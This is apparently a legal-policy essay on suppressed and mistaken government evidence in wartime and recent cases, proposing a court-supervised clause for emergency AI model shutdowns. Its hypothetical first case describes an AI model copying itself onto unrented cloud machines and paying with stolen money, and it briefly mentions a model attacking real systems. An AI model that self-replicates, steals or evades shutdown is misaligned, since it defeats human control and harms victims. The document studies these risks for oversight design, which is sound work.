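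In his original report, dated 15 April 1943, DeWitt wrote that time was not the problem, as Judge Mary Schroeder explained in *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987). He believed that nobody could ever reliably separate loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. Alarmed War Department officials suggested about 55 changes, which DeWitt resisted at first but then accepted. The revised report dropped his denial that time had been short and stated that "time was of the essence". In a memo dated eight days after the Supreme Court ruled in 1943, an official certified that he had watched the original drafts burn.

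The War Department also hid the original from the government's own lawyers. Edward Ennis of the Justice Department asked for the report and received only selected pages. But he had a report by Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, who had concluded that officials could assess people individually and quickly. According to Katyal's *Confession of Error*, Ringle also found that the most dangerous people were already known or in custody. Ennis warned Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who represented the government in the Supreme Court, that staying silent "might approximate the suppression of evidence", but the government's brief did not mention Ringle.

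By the time Korematsu's case arrived, the War Department had published the revised report. In it DeWitt claimed that Japanese Americans had been signalling to enemy ships and using illegal radio transmitters. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio traffic, both contradicted him. In April 1944 John Burling, another Justice Department lawyer, wrote that the department had "substantially incontrovertible evidence" that DeWitt's main factual claims were wrong, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*. A footnote in the government's brief was supposed to warn the justices, but it went through three versions:

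1. DeWitt's account was "in conflict with information in the possession of the Department of Justice".
2. After Fahy's changes, it was "in conflict with the views of this Department".
3. The footnote in the final brief mentioned no conflict at all.

The second version had already turned contrary evidence into a difference of opinion.

In 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a federal commission on the detentions, found the only surviving copy of DeWitt's original report in the National Archives. The legal historian Peter Irons found the Justice Department lawyers' memos in boxes of old case files. He told Densho, an archive of Japanese American history, that almost the first document he opened contained an accusation that the government was suppressing evidence.

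### What the courts could undo after 40 years

Korematsu and Hirabayashi each asked the courts for a writ of *coram nobis*, a rare order that corrects a factual error behind a criminal conviction after the person has served the sentence. The government offered to have the convictions cancelled if the courts made no findings about its conduct, but both trial judges refused. In *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984), Judge Marilyn Patel found that the government had given the courts a "selective record", and cancelled the conviction without deciding whether a complete record would have changed the result. In 1987, Judge Mary Schroeder and her colleagues on the appeals court concluded that the hidden evidence would probably have affected the Supreme Court's reasoning, and ordered both of Hirabayashi's convictions cancelled.

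But Patel pointed out that she could correct only errors of fact, so the Supreme Court's decision remained a precedent. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid $20,000 to each surviving detainee. In May 2011 Neal Katyal, then acting Solicitor General, admitted that Fahy had failed to tell the justices about Ringle's report and about the findings on radio signals. Katyal acknowledged that his office owes the Supreme Court a "duty of absolute candor", but his admission changed no judgment. The Court did not repudiate its decision until 2018, in the same ruling that upheld President Trump's travel ban.

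### The officers sent to Portland

In September 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth called 200 members of the Oregon National Guard into federal service to protect an immigration building in Portland after months of protests. The law he relied on allows this when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Judge Karin Immergut blocked the deployment on 4 October.

On 20 October 2025, in *State of Oregon v. Trump*, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to lift her order. The majority asked only whether the president's view of the facts fell within a "range of honest judgment". One of its main reasons for accepting that view was that the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, had sent 115 officers to Portland, "nearly 25%" of its officers nationwide. The number came from a sworn statement by Robert Cantu, a regional deputy director. Judge Susan Graber,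 dissenting, suspected that only about eight visiting officers had been there at a time. The majority replied that the Portland police had counted 26 officers on duty on one September day, and criticised her for dismissing sworn and undisputed evidence.

Three days later Oregon told the court that the figures were misleading. The Justice Department (2025) corrected them on 27 October. Cantu's figure of 115 counted deployments, and some officers had been deployed more than once. Not all of the officers were inspectors, who patrol buildings and respond to incidents.

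| Figure | What the panel accepted | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Officers sent to Portland | 115 | 86 |
| Inspectors among them | 115 | 65 |
| Share of the country's 497 inspectors | 23.1% | 13.1% |

The panel could have caught part of the error. Cantu's statement gave the size of the whole force as 776, so even 115 officers would have been only 15% of it.

The correction gives no reason to think that Cantu lied, and such a deferential panel might still have accepted the smaller number. The protests had closed the building for more than three weeks in the summer, and officers were working 12-hour shifts seven days a week. The Justice Department said it deeply regretted the errors but maintained that the deployments to Portland were unsustainable.

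The full appeal court paused the panel's decision the day after Oregon's letter, and the panel did not object, according to Law&Crime. The full court cancelled the decision on 28 October and agreed to rehear the case. A judge had asked for a vote on rehearing before Oregon reported the error, so the correction may not have been decisive. After a trial, Immergut permanently blocked the deployment on 7 November.

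On 23 December, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to allow a similar deployment around Chicago. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the military, not civilian officers. On that reading, the number of guards sent to Portland hardly mattered. Trump called off the Portland deployment on 31 December, and the government dropped its appeals in February 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops* (2025). No appeal court ruled on what should happen when a decision has relied on a false number.

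### The memo on Tren de Aragua

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". The ABA Journal notes that presidents had previously used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. President Trump invoked it on 14 March 2025 against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He declared that the gang was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government.

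On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, reached a different conclusion. According to NPR (2025), the council wrote in a memo that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with TDA" and was not directing the gang's movements to the United States, although some officials might tolerate the gang or work with it. A press freedom group obtained the memo on 5 May through a freedom of information request.

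About a week later, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office told Defense One (2025) that she wanted to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. In *Congressman Castro Statement on Director Gabbard's Firing of Top Two Officials*, Joaquin Castro (2025) accused her of firing them for telling the truth. The timing supports his accusation but does not prove her motive. Whatever her motive, other analysts now have reason to worry about contradicting a president's emergency declaration.

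The council wrote the memo three weeks after the proclamation, so it cannot show what Trump knew when he signed. But the government had the memo when it defended the proclamation in court. In June 2025 three detained Venezuelans asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to add it to the record. The ACLU complained in its *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025) that the government had relied heavily on an FBI assessment without submitting the council's contrary memo. The government opposed the request.

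In September the court ruled two to one for the detainees without having to choose between the assessments. *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) explains that the Act's conditions were not met even on the government's own facts. The dissenting judge, Andrew Oldham, accused his colleagues of second-guessing the president on foreign affairs. The full Fifth Circuit then cancelled the ruling and reheard the case.

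In *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026), the court never decided whether the proclamation was lawful. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod dismissed the appeal on 13 August because the government had by then removed all three men under ordinary immigration law, which left the court with nothing to order. Judge James Ho would have upheld the proclamation, arguing that courts must defer when a president declares an invasion.

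The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *The End of the Alien Enemies*, sees this as a practical defeat for the government. As far as anyone knows, it has removed nobody under the Act since 15 March 2025, largely because the Supreme Court required that detainees receive notice and a chance to go to court. But he warns that no binding precedent prevents this president or a later one from relying on the proclamation again.

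### Giving the court the contrary evidence

A ministry that has to record the evidence against its own order can still leave out what other agencies know. An AI emergency law should therefore require each agency separately to give the court any evidence it holds that seriously undermines the order. A certificate from the government's lawyers covers only what they know, and in 1943 the War Department was hiding evidence from them. If a ministry suspends Northlake's model, every agency that has tested it should have to file its results. Agencies should file the original documents, because a description can be softened, as Fahy softened the footnote.

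A duty to disclose would have mattered most in *Hirabayashi*. The justices would have had Ringle's report before they ruled, and it directly contradicted the claim that individual assessments would take too long. In the Alien Enemies Act case, the duty would have given the judges the intelligence memo without a dispute. But the memo would have made no difference to Ho, who thought the declaration alone was enough, so a duty to disclose needs a trigger that requires judges to examine the facts.

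Courts defer to the executive on national security partly because it has experienced analysts, as McCord notes in *Deference to the Executive* (2025). When a minister has overruled those analysts, the judge should therefore at least ask why. The minister may have a good answer, since agencies can disagree in good faith, as the FBI and the council apparently did about the gang.

Officials could evade a duty to disclose contrary evidence by never requesting an assessment they expect to dislike, or by burying a damaging one among 50,000 pages. Each agency should have to put its strongest contrary evidence at the front of its file, with a signed explanation of no more than two pages. If no agency has looked for contrary evidence, officials should have to state that in the file.

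### Sworn statements with the data attached

Justice Robert Jackson complained in *Korematsu* that the Court had only DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement, untested by any cross-examination". If DeWitt had testified, a lawyer could have asked whether he had written any earlier drafts. DeWitt would then have had to reveal the original report or commit perjury.

Cantu was a named official who swore to his figures, and they were still wrong. An oath discourages lying but does little to prevent honest mistakes, and in Portland it made the judges more confident in a mistaken number. The law should therefore require witnesses to attach the data behind every important figure and explain how they counted it. A list of Cantu's deployments would have shown repeated names. The same check would help if a ministry reported 115 attacks by Northlake's model but the logs showed only 40 sessions, some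 of them recorded several times by the software.

A ministry could still choose a witness who knows nothing about the unfavourable tests, which is one more reason to let the court summon the people who ran them.

### Protecting analysts and laboratory staff

Analysts will write fewer contrary assessments if they lose their jobs for doing so. For two years after an emergency order, a ministry should not be able to dismiss or demote anyone who disputed the evidence, or withdraw their security clearance, unless it can persuade an independent board that it would have done the same had they not disputed it. In the Venezuelan case, Gabbard would have had to give that board specific reasons for dismissing Collins and Langan-Riekhof.

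An American statute might fail to protect officials as senior as those two, because the Constitution gives the president broad power to remove them. A statute can more easily protect what they wrote. An analyst could deposit a sealed copy of a dissent with the court before the hearing, so that the dissent would stay in the case even if the analyst were dismissed.

People at AI companies need protection too. Northlake's engineers may know that the company is hiding a danger, while an employee of a competitor may know that somebody edited the transcript the competitor gave the ministry. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks at large AI developers. It was written with hidden dangers in mind. An emergency law should also protect people who report that a danger is exaggerated or invented, and should override any confidentiality agreement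 that stops them from telling the court.

Managers can still punish dissenters in ways that are hard to prove, such as by leaving them out of important projects. Some dissenters will also be mistaken or secretly working for one side. The court should treat a dissent as a reason to examine the evidence more closely, not as proof that the order is wrong.

### A continuing duty to correct

American lawyers must already correct important false statements they have made to a court, but under the usual professional rule this duty ends with the case and does not bind the agency that supplied the facts. A statute could provide: "Anyone who has given evidence about an emergency order must tell the court within 24 hours of learning that an important part of it was wrong. This duty has no time limit."

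In *Korematsu*, a duty to correct the record would have required the government to do so in April 1944, when Burling wrote his memo, eight months before the Court ruled. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it would have required Emil Michael to tell the court whether he still believed the claim about disabling Claude, which his second declaration omitted. Developers need the same duty because their first accounts can also be wrong, as Anthropic's was when it explained why Claude had attacked real systems.

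The rule would have done less in Portland, where the department sent its correction four days after Oregon complained. The department seems to have found the mistake only while preparing its reply. Officials who suspect a problem may also avoid looking into it, because they have nothing to correct until they know. The law could address both problems by requiring each witness to recheck the data and renew the oath before every deadline in the order's timetable. For a suspended model, the first renewal would come before the confirmation hearing on day 7.

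### Reopening the case automatically

Whoever made an error has an interest in calling it harmless, so the court should decide how much the error matters. The court should have to hold a new hearing within three days of receiving a correction, unless the error is obviously trivial. The order should stay in force until then, since one wrong figure doesn't show that the model is safe.

The two reopened wartime cases suggest different tests for that hearing. Patel thought it was enough that the government had withheld relevant evidence, while Schroeder also asked whether the evidence would probably have mattered. Patel's test suits a decades-old conviction, but it could put a dangerous model back online because an official left out a minor report. Schroeder's test would make the developer argue about what an earlier judge would have thought. For a current order, it would be better to make the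 government prove its case again, without the false evidence and with anything it had withheld. In Portland, the judges would have had to decide whether sending 13% of the inspectors was enough to support the government's case.

There should be no time limit on reopening a case. *Coram nobis* is not available in American civil cases, and a dispute over an AI order would normally be civil. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60, a party usually has one year to raise new evidence or an opponent's fraud. After that, it generally has to prove a fraud on the court itself, which is much harder. A one-year limit would have expired long before Herzig-Yoshinaga found DeWitt's report.

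A government can also avoid a ruling by ending the dispute, as the US government did when it removed the three Venezuelans. A ministry that expects to lose could lift its order the night before the hearing. Congress cannot tell federal courts to continue such a case, because the Constitution limits them to live disputes. But a claim for money usually keeps a dispute alive. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that even a claim for one dollar can be enough. The Venezuelans had no such claim because they had asked only for declarations and court orders. If Congress let developers sue the government for compensation over mistaken orders, it would also let courts rule on orders that officials had already withdrawn.

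Customers who lost access to the model should also be able to ask for a reopening, in case the developer settles and drops its claim.

### Penalties for knowing falsehood

Nobody went to prison for altering DeWitt's report or burning the drafts. An AI emergency law should make it a crime to knowingly give false evidence, to alter or destroy evidence, or to withhold evidence the law requires people to disclose. It should also cover an official who strongly suspects a transcript is forged and deliberately avoids checking. It should not cover honest mistakes like the one in Portland, because witnesses who fear prosecution for a miscount will stop giving numbers.

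The threat of prison might have stopped the changes to DeWitt's report, since several people had to take part and any of them could have refused. But prosecutors usually work for the same government as the officials they would have to charge, and a president can pardon those officials. In 1944 some of the people responsible for withholding the evidence were running the government's side of the case at the Justice Department. The court therefore needs penalties it can impose itself. It could fine the agency, refer lawyers to the body that licenses them, and refuse further emergency evidence from an official who has lied.

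Companies should face fines large enough that they expect to lose money by lying, even though they might not be caught. Suppose a competitor expects to gain $200 million in new business by forging a transcript that takes Northlake's model offline, and has a one in four chance of being caught. A fine of $500 million would cost it $125 million on average, so forgery would still be profitable. The fine would have to be more than $800 million. The competitor should also have to compensate Northlake and its customers. If Northlake lied instead, by deleting logs that showed a real danger, its fine should be calculated the same way.

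Fines this large could discourage honest reports. A company that finds a possible jailbreak in a competitor's model might say nothing because it cannot be sure the finding is right. The law should therefore protect any company that reports in good faith, hands over its original data and states its doubts, even if the finding turns out to be wrong.

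## A model clause tested on three emergencies

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is a useful precedent for combining these safeguards in one clause, because it gives ministers enormous powers that expire quickly. Under Part 2 of the Act, an emergency includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by killing people or disrupting supplies of water, energy or money. An AI attack on a water plant could easily qualify. The monarch, or a senior minister if waiting for the monarch might cause serious delay, can then make emergency regulations. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including authorising the destruction of property without compensation, so a minister could in principle have a model's weights deleted.

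Whoever makes the regulations must first be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the measure is necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. The regulations must begin with a statement that names the emergency and declares that these conditions are met and that the measures are proportionate. The Act also sets limits:

- The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to meet within five days.
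- They cannot ban strikes, force anyone into military service, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act.
- They can create only minor offences, with at most three months in prison. Tougher penalties for forging evidence would have to be in permanent law before an emergency starts.

Ministers can also make new regulations when the old ones lapse. In 2004, MPs considered an amendment that would have ended any series of regulations after 90 days (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 25*, 2004), but the final Act has no such limit. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) criticises the Act's subjective wording for not expressly requiring the minister to be reasonable, but still considers the Act's safeguards much stronger than those of the laws that ministers used against Covid-19.

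No government has used Part 2, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). In March 2020 ministers imposed the Covid lockdown under a 1984 public health law, which let them act before Parliament had approved a draft. By the end of the 2019–21 session they had made 425 sets of Covid regulations, 86 of them under that law's urgent procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022). Moosavian and colleagues suspect that ministers wanted to avoid closer oversight. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness defended the choice of other laws, calling monthly renewal "untenable". That objection is fair for a pandemic that lasts for years, but weaker for an AI model that experts can test within a week. The use of other laws for Covid is one more reason to stop ministers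 from switching to another law on the same facts.

### The clause

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that American proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The clause below addresses all three. It keeps the British Act's opening statement and automatic expiry but replaces "if satisfied" with facts that a court must find. "The court" means a trial court that can hear witnesses.

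1. **Power.** The Minister may order a developer, or any company whose machines run a model, to throttle, suspend or disconnect that model. The Minister may take control of a laboratory only if the developer cannot or will not carry out a suspension.
2. **Trigger.** An order is lawful only if (a) the model did a stated thing on a stated date; (b) its own actions, or help that no other public tool offers, made a material difference; (c) a repeat on the scale feared would probably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage; (d) that harm is likely within 30 days; (e) no lesser measure would prevent it; and (f) nobody acting for the state staged the event.
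3. **Certificate.** Before the order takes effect, the Minister signs for the reasons, an assessor for the technical facts and a records officer for the completeness of the file. The court's clerk picks the assessor and the records officer from lists fixed in advance. Nobody may sign who has a stake in the developer or a competitor, negotiated with either in the past year, supplied the evidence or already announced the result.
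4. **Record.** The file contains the evidence for and against each condition, every reason for the order, and the name of whoever first proposed it. The clerk receives its hash before the order takes effect. Within 48 hours the Minister adds a comparison with similar models, the ministry's dealings with the developer and its competitors, and a test that would let the model restart. An order without this record has no effect, and a later hearing does not cure the defect.
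5. **Preservation.** Everyone who receives or relies on the order must keep all relevant evidence from the first hour.
6. **Proof.** A pause of up to seven days requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the conditions, taken together, are met. A longer suspension requires reasonable grounds to believe it. A permanent recall or a takeover requires clear and convincing evidence from at least two independent sources.
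7. **Independent re-run.** Before the hearing, people who do not answer to whoever made the claim must test it on the escrowed copy of the model. The court may give them one extra week.
8. **Secret evidence.** The Minister must tell the developer enough to answer each allegation. The judge must read anything withheld, and a special advocate may challenge it. No order may stand if it depends mainly on allegations the developer could not answer.
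9. **Hearing.** The Minister must prove the case within seven days, or within two days for a takeover. The court decides for itself whether (a), (b) and (f) are true, and whether the Minister's forecasts on the rest are reasonable, using all the evidence available that day. If the developer produces evidence that an item is false, the court may rely on the item only if the Minister proves it is probably genuine. A duty judge may end the order earlier.
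10. **Expiry.** The order ends after seven days unless the court confirms or extends it, after 30 days unless the legislature votes to continue it, and after 90 days unless the court orders a permanent recall. The developer may then restart the model without permission. No official may restrict the same model on the same facts under any other law.
11. **Correction.** Anyone who gave evidence must tell the court within 24 hours of learning that an important part was wrong. The court then hears the case again within three days.
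12. **Penalties.** It is a crime to knowingly give false evidence, to destroy evidence or to withhold evidence that this clause requires. The court may fine a ministry or a company, and may order compensation for a mistaken order.

In the three cases below, Northlake earns $10 million a day from its newest model.

### Case one: the model really is copying itself

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, four cloud companies find eight copies of Northlake's model on machines that nobody at Northlake rented. The copies double in number every 20 minutes and are paying for the machines with money stolen from small businesses, about $2,000 per copy. By 9:40, when the minister, the assessor and the records officer sign a three-page file, there are 32 copies.

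Copying files does not injure anyone, so the severity condition could have blocked this order. The minister has to forecast what harm the copying will lead to. In under five hours, fourteen more doublings would produce about 524,000 copies and roughly $1 billion in thefts. Growth would slow as rentable machines ran out, but the forecast is reasonable.

- **6 hours.** The duty judge has the short file and billing records from the four companies. They have stopped 60 of the 64 copies that existed by 10 a.m. The other four are on machines abroad, where banks have frozen the accounts that paid for them. Northlake suggests that a thief may have stolen the weights and started the copies by hand. The judge cannot tell yet, and leaves the pause in place.
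- **72 hours.** Experts have matched the weights on the stopped machines to the escrowed copy. The machines' saved memory contains the model's own commands and no human login, which makes a thief unlikely. Independent testers see the model copy itself in 11 of 40 runs on a sealed network.
- **14 days.** The court confirmed the suspension on day 7. Northlake has since removed the model's access to its own weights, and the repaired model has passed the restart test of 500 runs without copying itself. The ministry repeated the test and did not object, so the model goes back online.

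The suspension costs Northlake $140 million, and it gets no compensation because the order was right. The number of copies quadrupled during the 40 minutes officials spent writing and signing the file. If the assessor had taken another hour to answer the phone, that number would have grown eightfold. At least one assessor on the court's list therefore needs to be on duty at all hours.

The clause covers other companies as well as Northlake because suspending Northlake's own service would not have stopped copies on their machines. The AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives allows orders only to the "covered entity at issue", which would probably leave out most of those companies. It also gives a developer up to 15 days to report an incident. Some technical tools already exist. One product from Salesforce's MuleSoft stops an AI agent by blocking the credentials it needs, according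 to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Copies that use stolen accounts would be harder to block. In November, California officials proposed making developers prepare independently verified shutdown plans and letting the state order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Rehearsing such a plan could save the minutes that mattered most in this emergency.

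### Case two: a competitor forges the logs

Southmere, a fictional competitor, gives the ministry 300 pages of logs that appear to record Northlake's model entering a hospital group's network and changing insulin doses. Southmere supplies software to the hospitals, so it could plausibly have such logs. The minister believes the logs and orders a pause.

- **6 hours.** The duty judge sees detailed logs, an alarming danger and a sincere minister. The hash matches, but it would match a forgery too. Northlake says it has no record of any such session. The logs are enough for a reasonable suspicion, so the pause continues.
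- **72 hours.** The hospital's firewall and its internet provider have no record of traffic from Northlake that night. Northlake's own hashed logs contain no session either. Its engineers have now read the original file and noticed commands timed at 2:30 a.m. on the night the clocks went forward from 2 to 3, so that time never existed. The ministry cannot prove that the logs are genuine, and the judge ends the order on day 4.
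- **14 days.** The court has Southmere's internal messages and knows which employee wrote the logs. It refers the employee and two managers to prosecutors, and orders Southmere to compensate Northlake and the customers who lost service. The minister faces no penalty.

The forgery keeps the model offline for four days, and Northlake loses $40 million and any customers who don't come back. Under the Kill Switch Act, Northlake could still have been waiting on day 4 for the Secretary to answer its request for reconsideration.

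A foreign intelligence service could fabricate more convincing evidence than Southmere by also planting false entries in the hospital's firewall and the internet provider's records. An independent re-run would not expose the fabrication if the model really could break into hospitals. The court might then find reasonable grounds to believe the logs and confirm the suspension on day 7. But Northlake's deposited logs would still contradict the planted records, so the government would struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence for a permanent recall. The order would end on day 90 at the latest, after costing Northlake $900 million.

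### Case three: a true but minor flaw

Northlake's founder publishes an article accusing the minister of incompetence. Nine days later, the minister suspends Northlake's model because it will write code that breaks into a common type of office printer. The assessor confirms this in nine of ten attempts and notes that the manufacturer fixed the flaw two years ago. The minister writes that hospitals still use 40,000 printers without the fix, and that each break-in could cost $25,000, which comes to exactly $1 billion.

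- **6 hours.** The duty judge finds the total suspiciously convenient but has no other estimate. Northlake says the attack code is already public. The ministry answers that the model can adapt it to new printers. The judge leaves the pause in place.
- **72 hours.** The second part of the file has arrived. The assessor found that three competitors' models write and adapt the same code at least eight times in ten, and the ministry has not acted against any of them. Northlake could also block these requests with a simple filter. The judge ends the order at hour 84 because other public tools offer the same help and a lesser measure would work. The judge doesn't need to decide what the minister's motive was.
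- **14 days.** Northlake asks the court to rule on the motive, so that the ministry has to pay from its own budget. The morning after the article appeared, the minister's adviser had asked the testers, "What do we have on Northlake?" The court finds that the minister's real reason was missing from the file.

Northlake loses $35 million in three and a half days. The minister signed a file that was supposed to contain every reason for the shutdown. Leaving out the real one could be a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that the minister did it knowingly. A minister who wanted to frighten critics might accept that risk for a three-day shutdown, and other founders may decide not to publish their articles.

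A drafter cannot remove this drawback without making the first case more dangerous. At six hours, the cases look much alike to the judge, who has a short file, technical evidence that looks plausible, and an objection from the developer. A judge strict enough to end the printer order that evening might also have let the model go on copying itself.

### How people could defeat the clause

**Certifiers could collude.** Suppose one in ten assessors and one in ten records officers would sign a false certificate. If the clerk picks both at random, the minister gets two accomplices about one time in 100, whereas a minister who chose them personally could get two every time. The clause therefore already helps, and one more sentence would make a conspiracy less stable: "The first signatory to reveal a false certificate to the court is immune from prosecution for it." Competition authorities use similar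 promises to break up price-fixing cartels. This wording helps much less if the government also controls who gets on to the lists.

**The court could still defer to the minister.** A judge can copy out the minister's reasons and call them independent findings. The law could require a public finding on each condition, citing the evidence, and end the order if the judge does not provide one. It could also assign cases at random, which helps if only some judges are deferential. But the majority in *Liversidge* deferred despite the law's objective wording. If all the judges do the same, Southmere's forged logs could keep Northlake offline until the legislature votes on day 30, and a legislature loyal to the minister could let the case continue to a permanent recall.

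**An official could ignore the court.** Lawfare, a legal affairs site, tracks cases in which the US government has failed to comply with courts on unlawful detention. Officials have physical control of the people they detain, but a suspended model usually runs on machines that belong to its developer or a cloud company, so the minister needs those companies to keep obeying. A drafter can protect companies that stop: "Nobody may be punished, or lose a government contract or licence, for ignoring an order that has ended." A company with a court ruling and this protection could switch the model back on. No wording would help much after a takeover, when officials control the building and may have police at the entrance, which is another reason to make takeovers rare.

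**A developer could destroy its logs.** In the first case, Northlake might delete every record of how the copying began. Hourly hashes would expose the deletion but could not restore the logs. The court could treat the missing logs as evidence against Northlake, which should be enough for a suspension but not for a permanent recall. It would be better to require developers to send encrypted copies of their logs, not just hashes, to an independent keeper every hour. This would do much to preserve existing logs, but a developer that expects trouble could still stop logging.

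**Officials could apply pressure without making an order.** A minister might call Northlake's chief executive, mention a contract due for renewal, and suggest delaying the next model. If the company agrees, there is no order, no file and no deadline. A drafter could add: "If an official asks a developer to restrict a model and refers to any legal power, penalty, contract or benefit, the request is an order under this clause." The law could also require both sides to log such calls, and let customers challenge the order if the developer stays silent.

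American courts already offer some protection against this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing somebody for their speech. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop dealing with it. The group had a strong reason to sue because it was the one being punished. A developer that gives in is less likely to sue, since it usually wants to stay on good terms with the government, and its customers may never learn why a model was late. If the minister only remarks over dinner that a release seems premature, Northlake may delay it even though nobody has made a threat that a court could examine.
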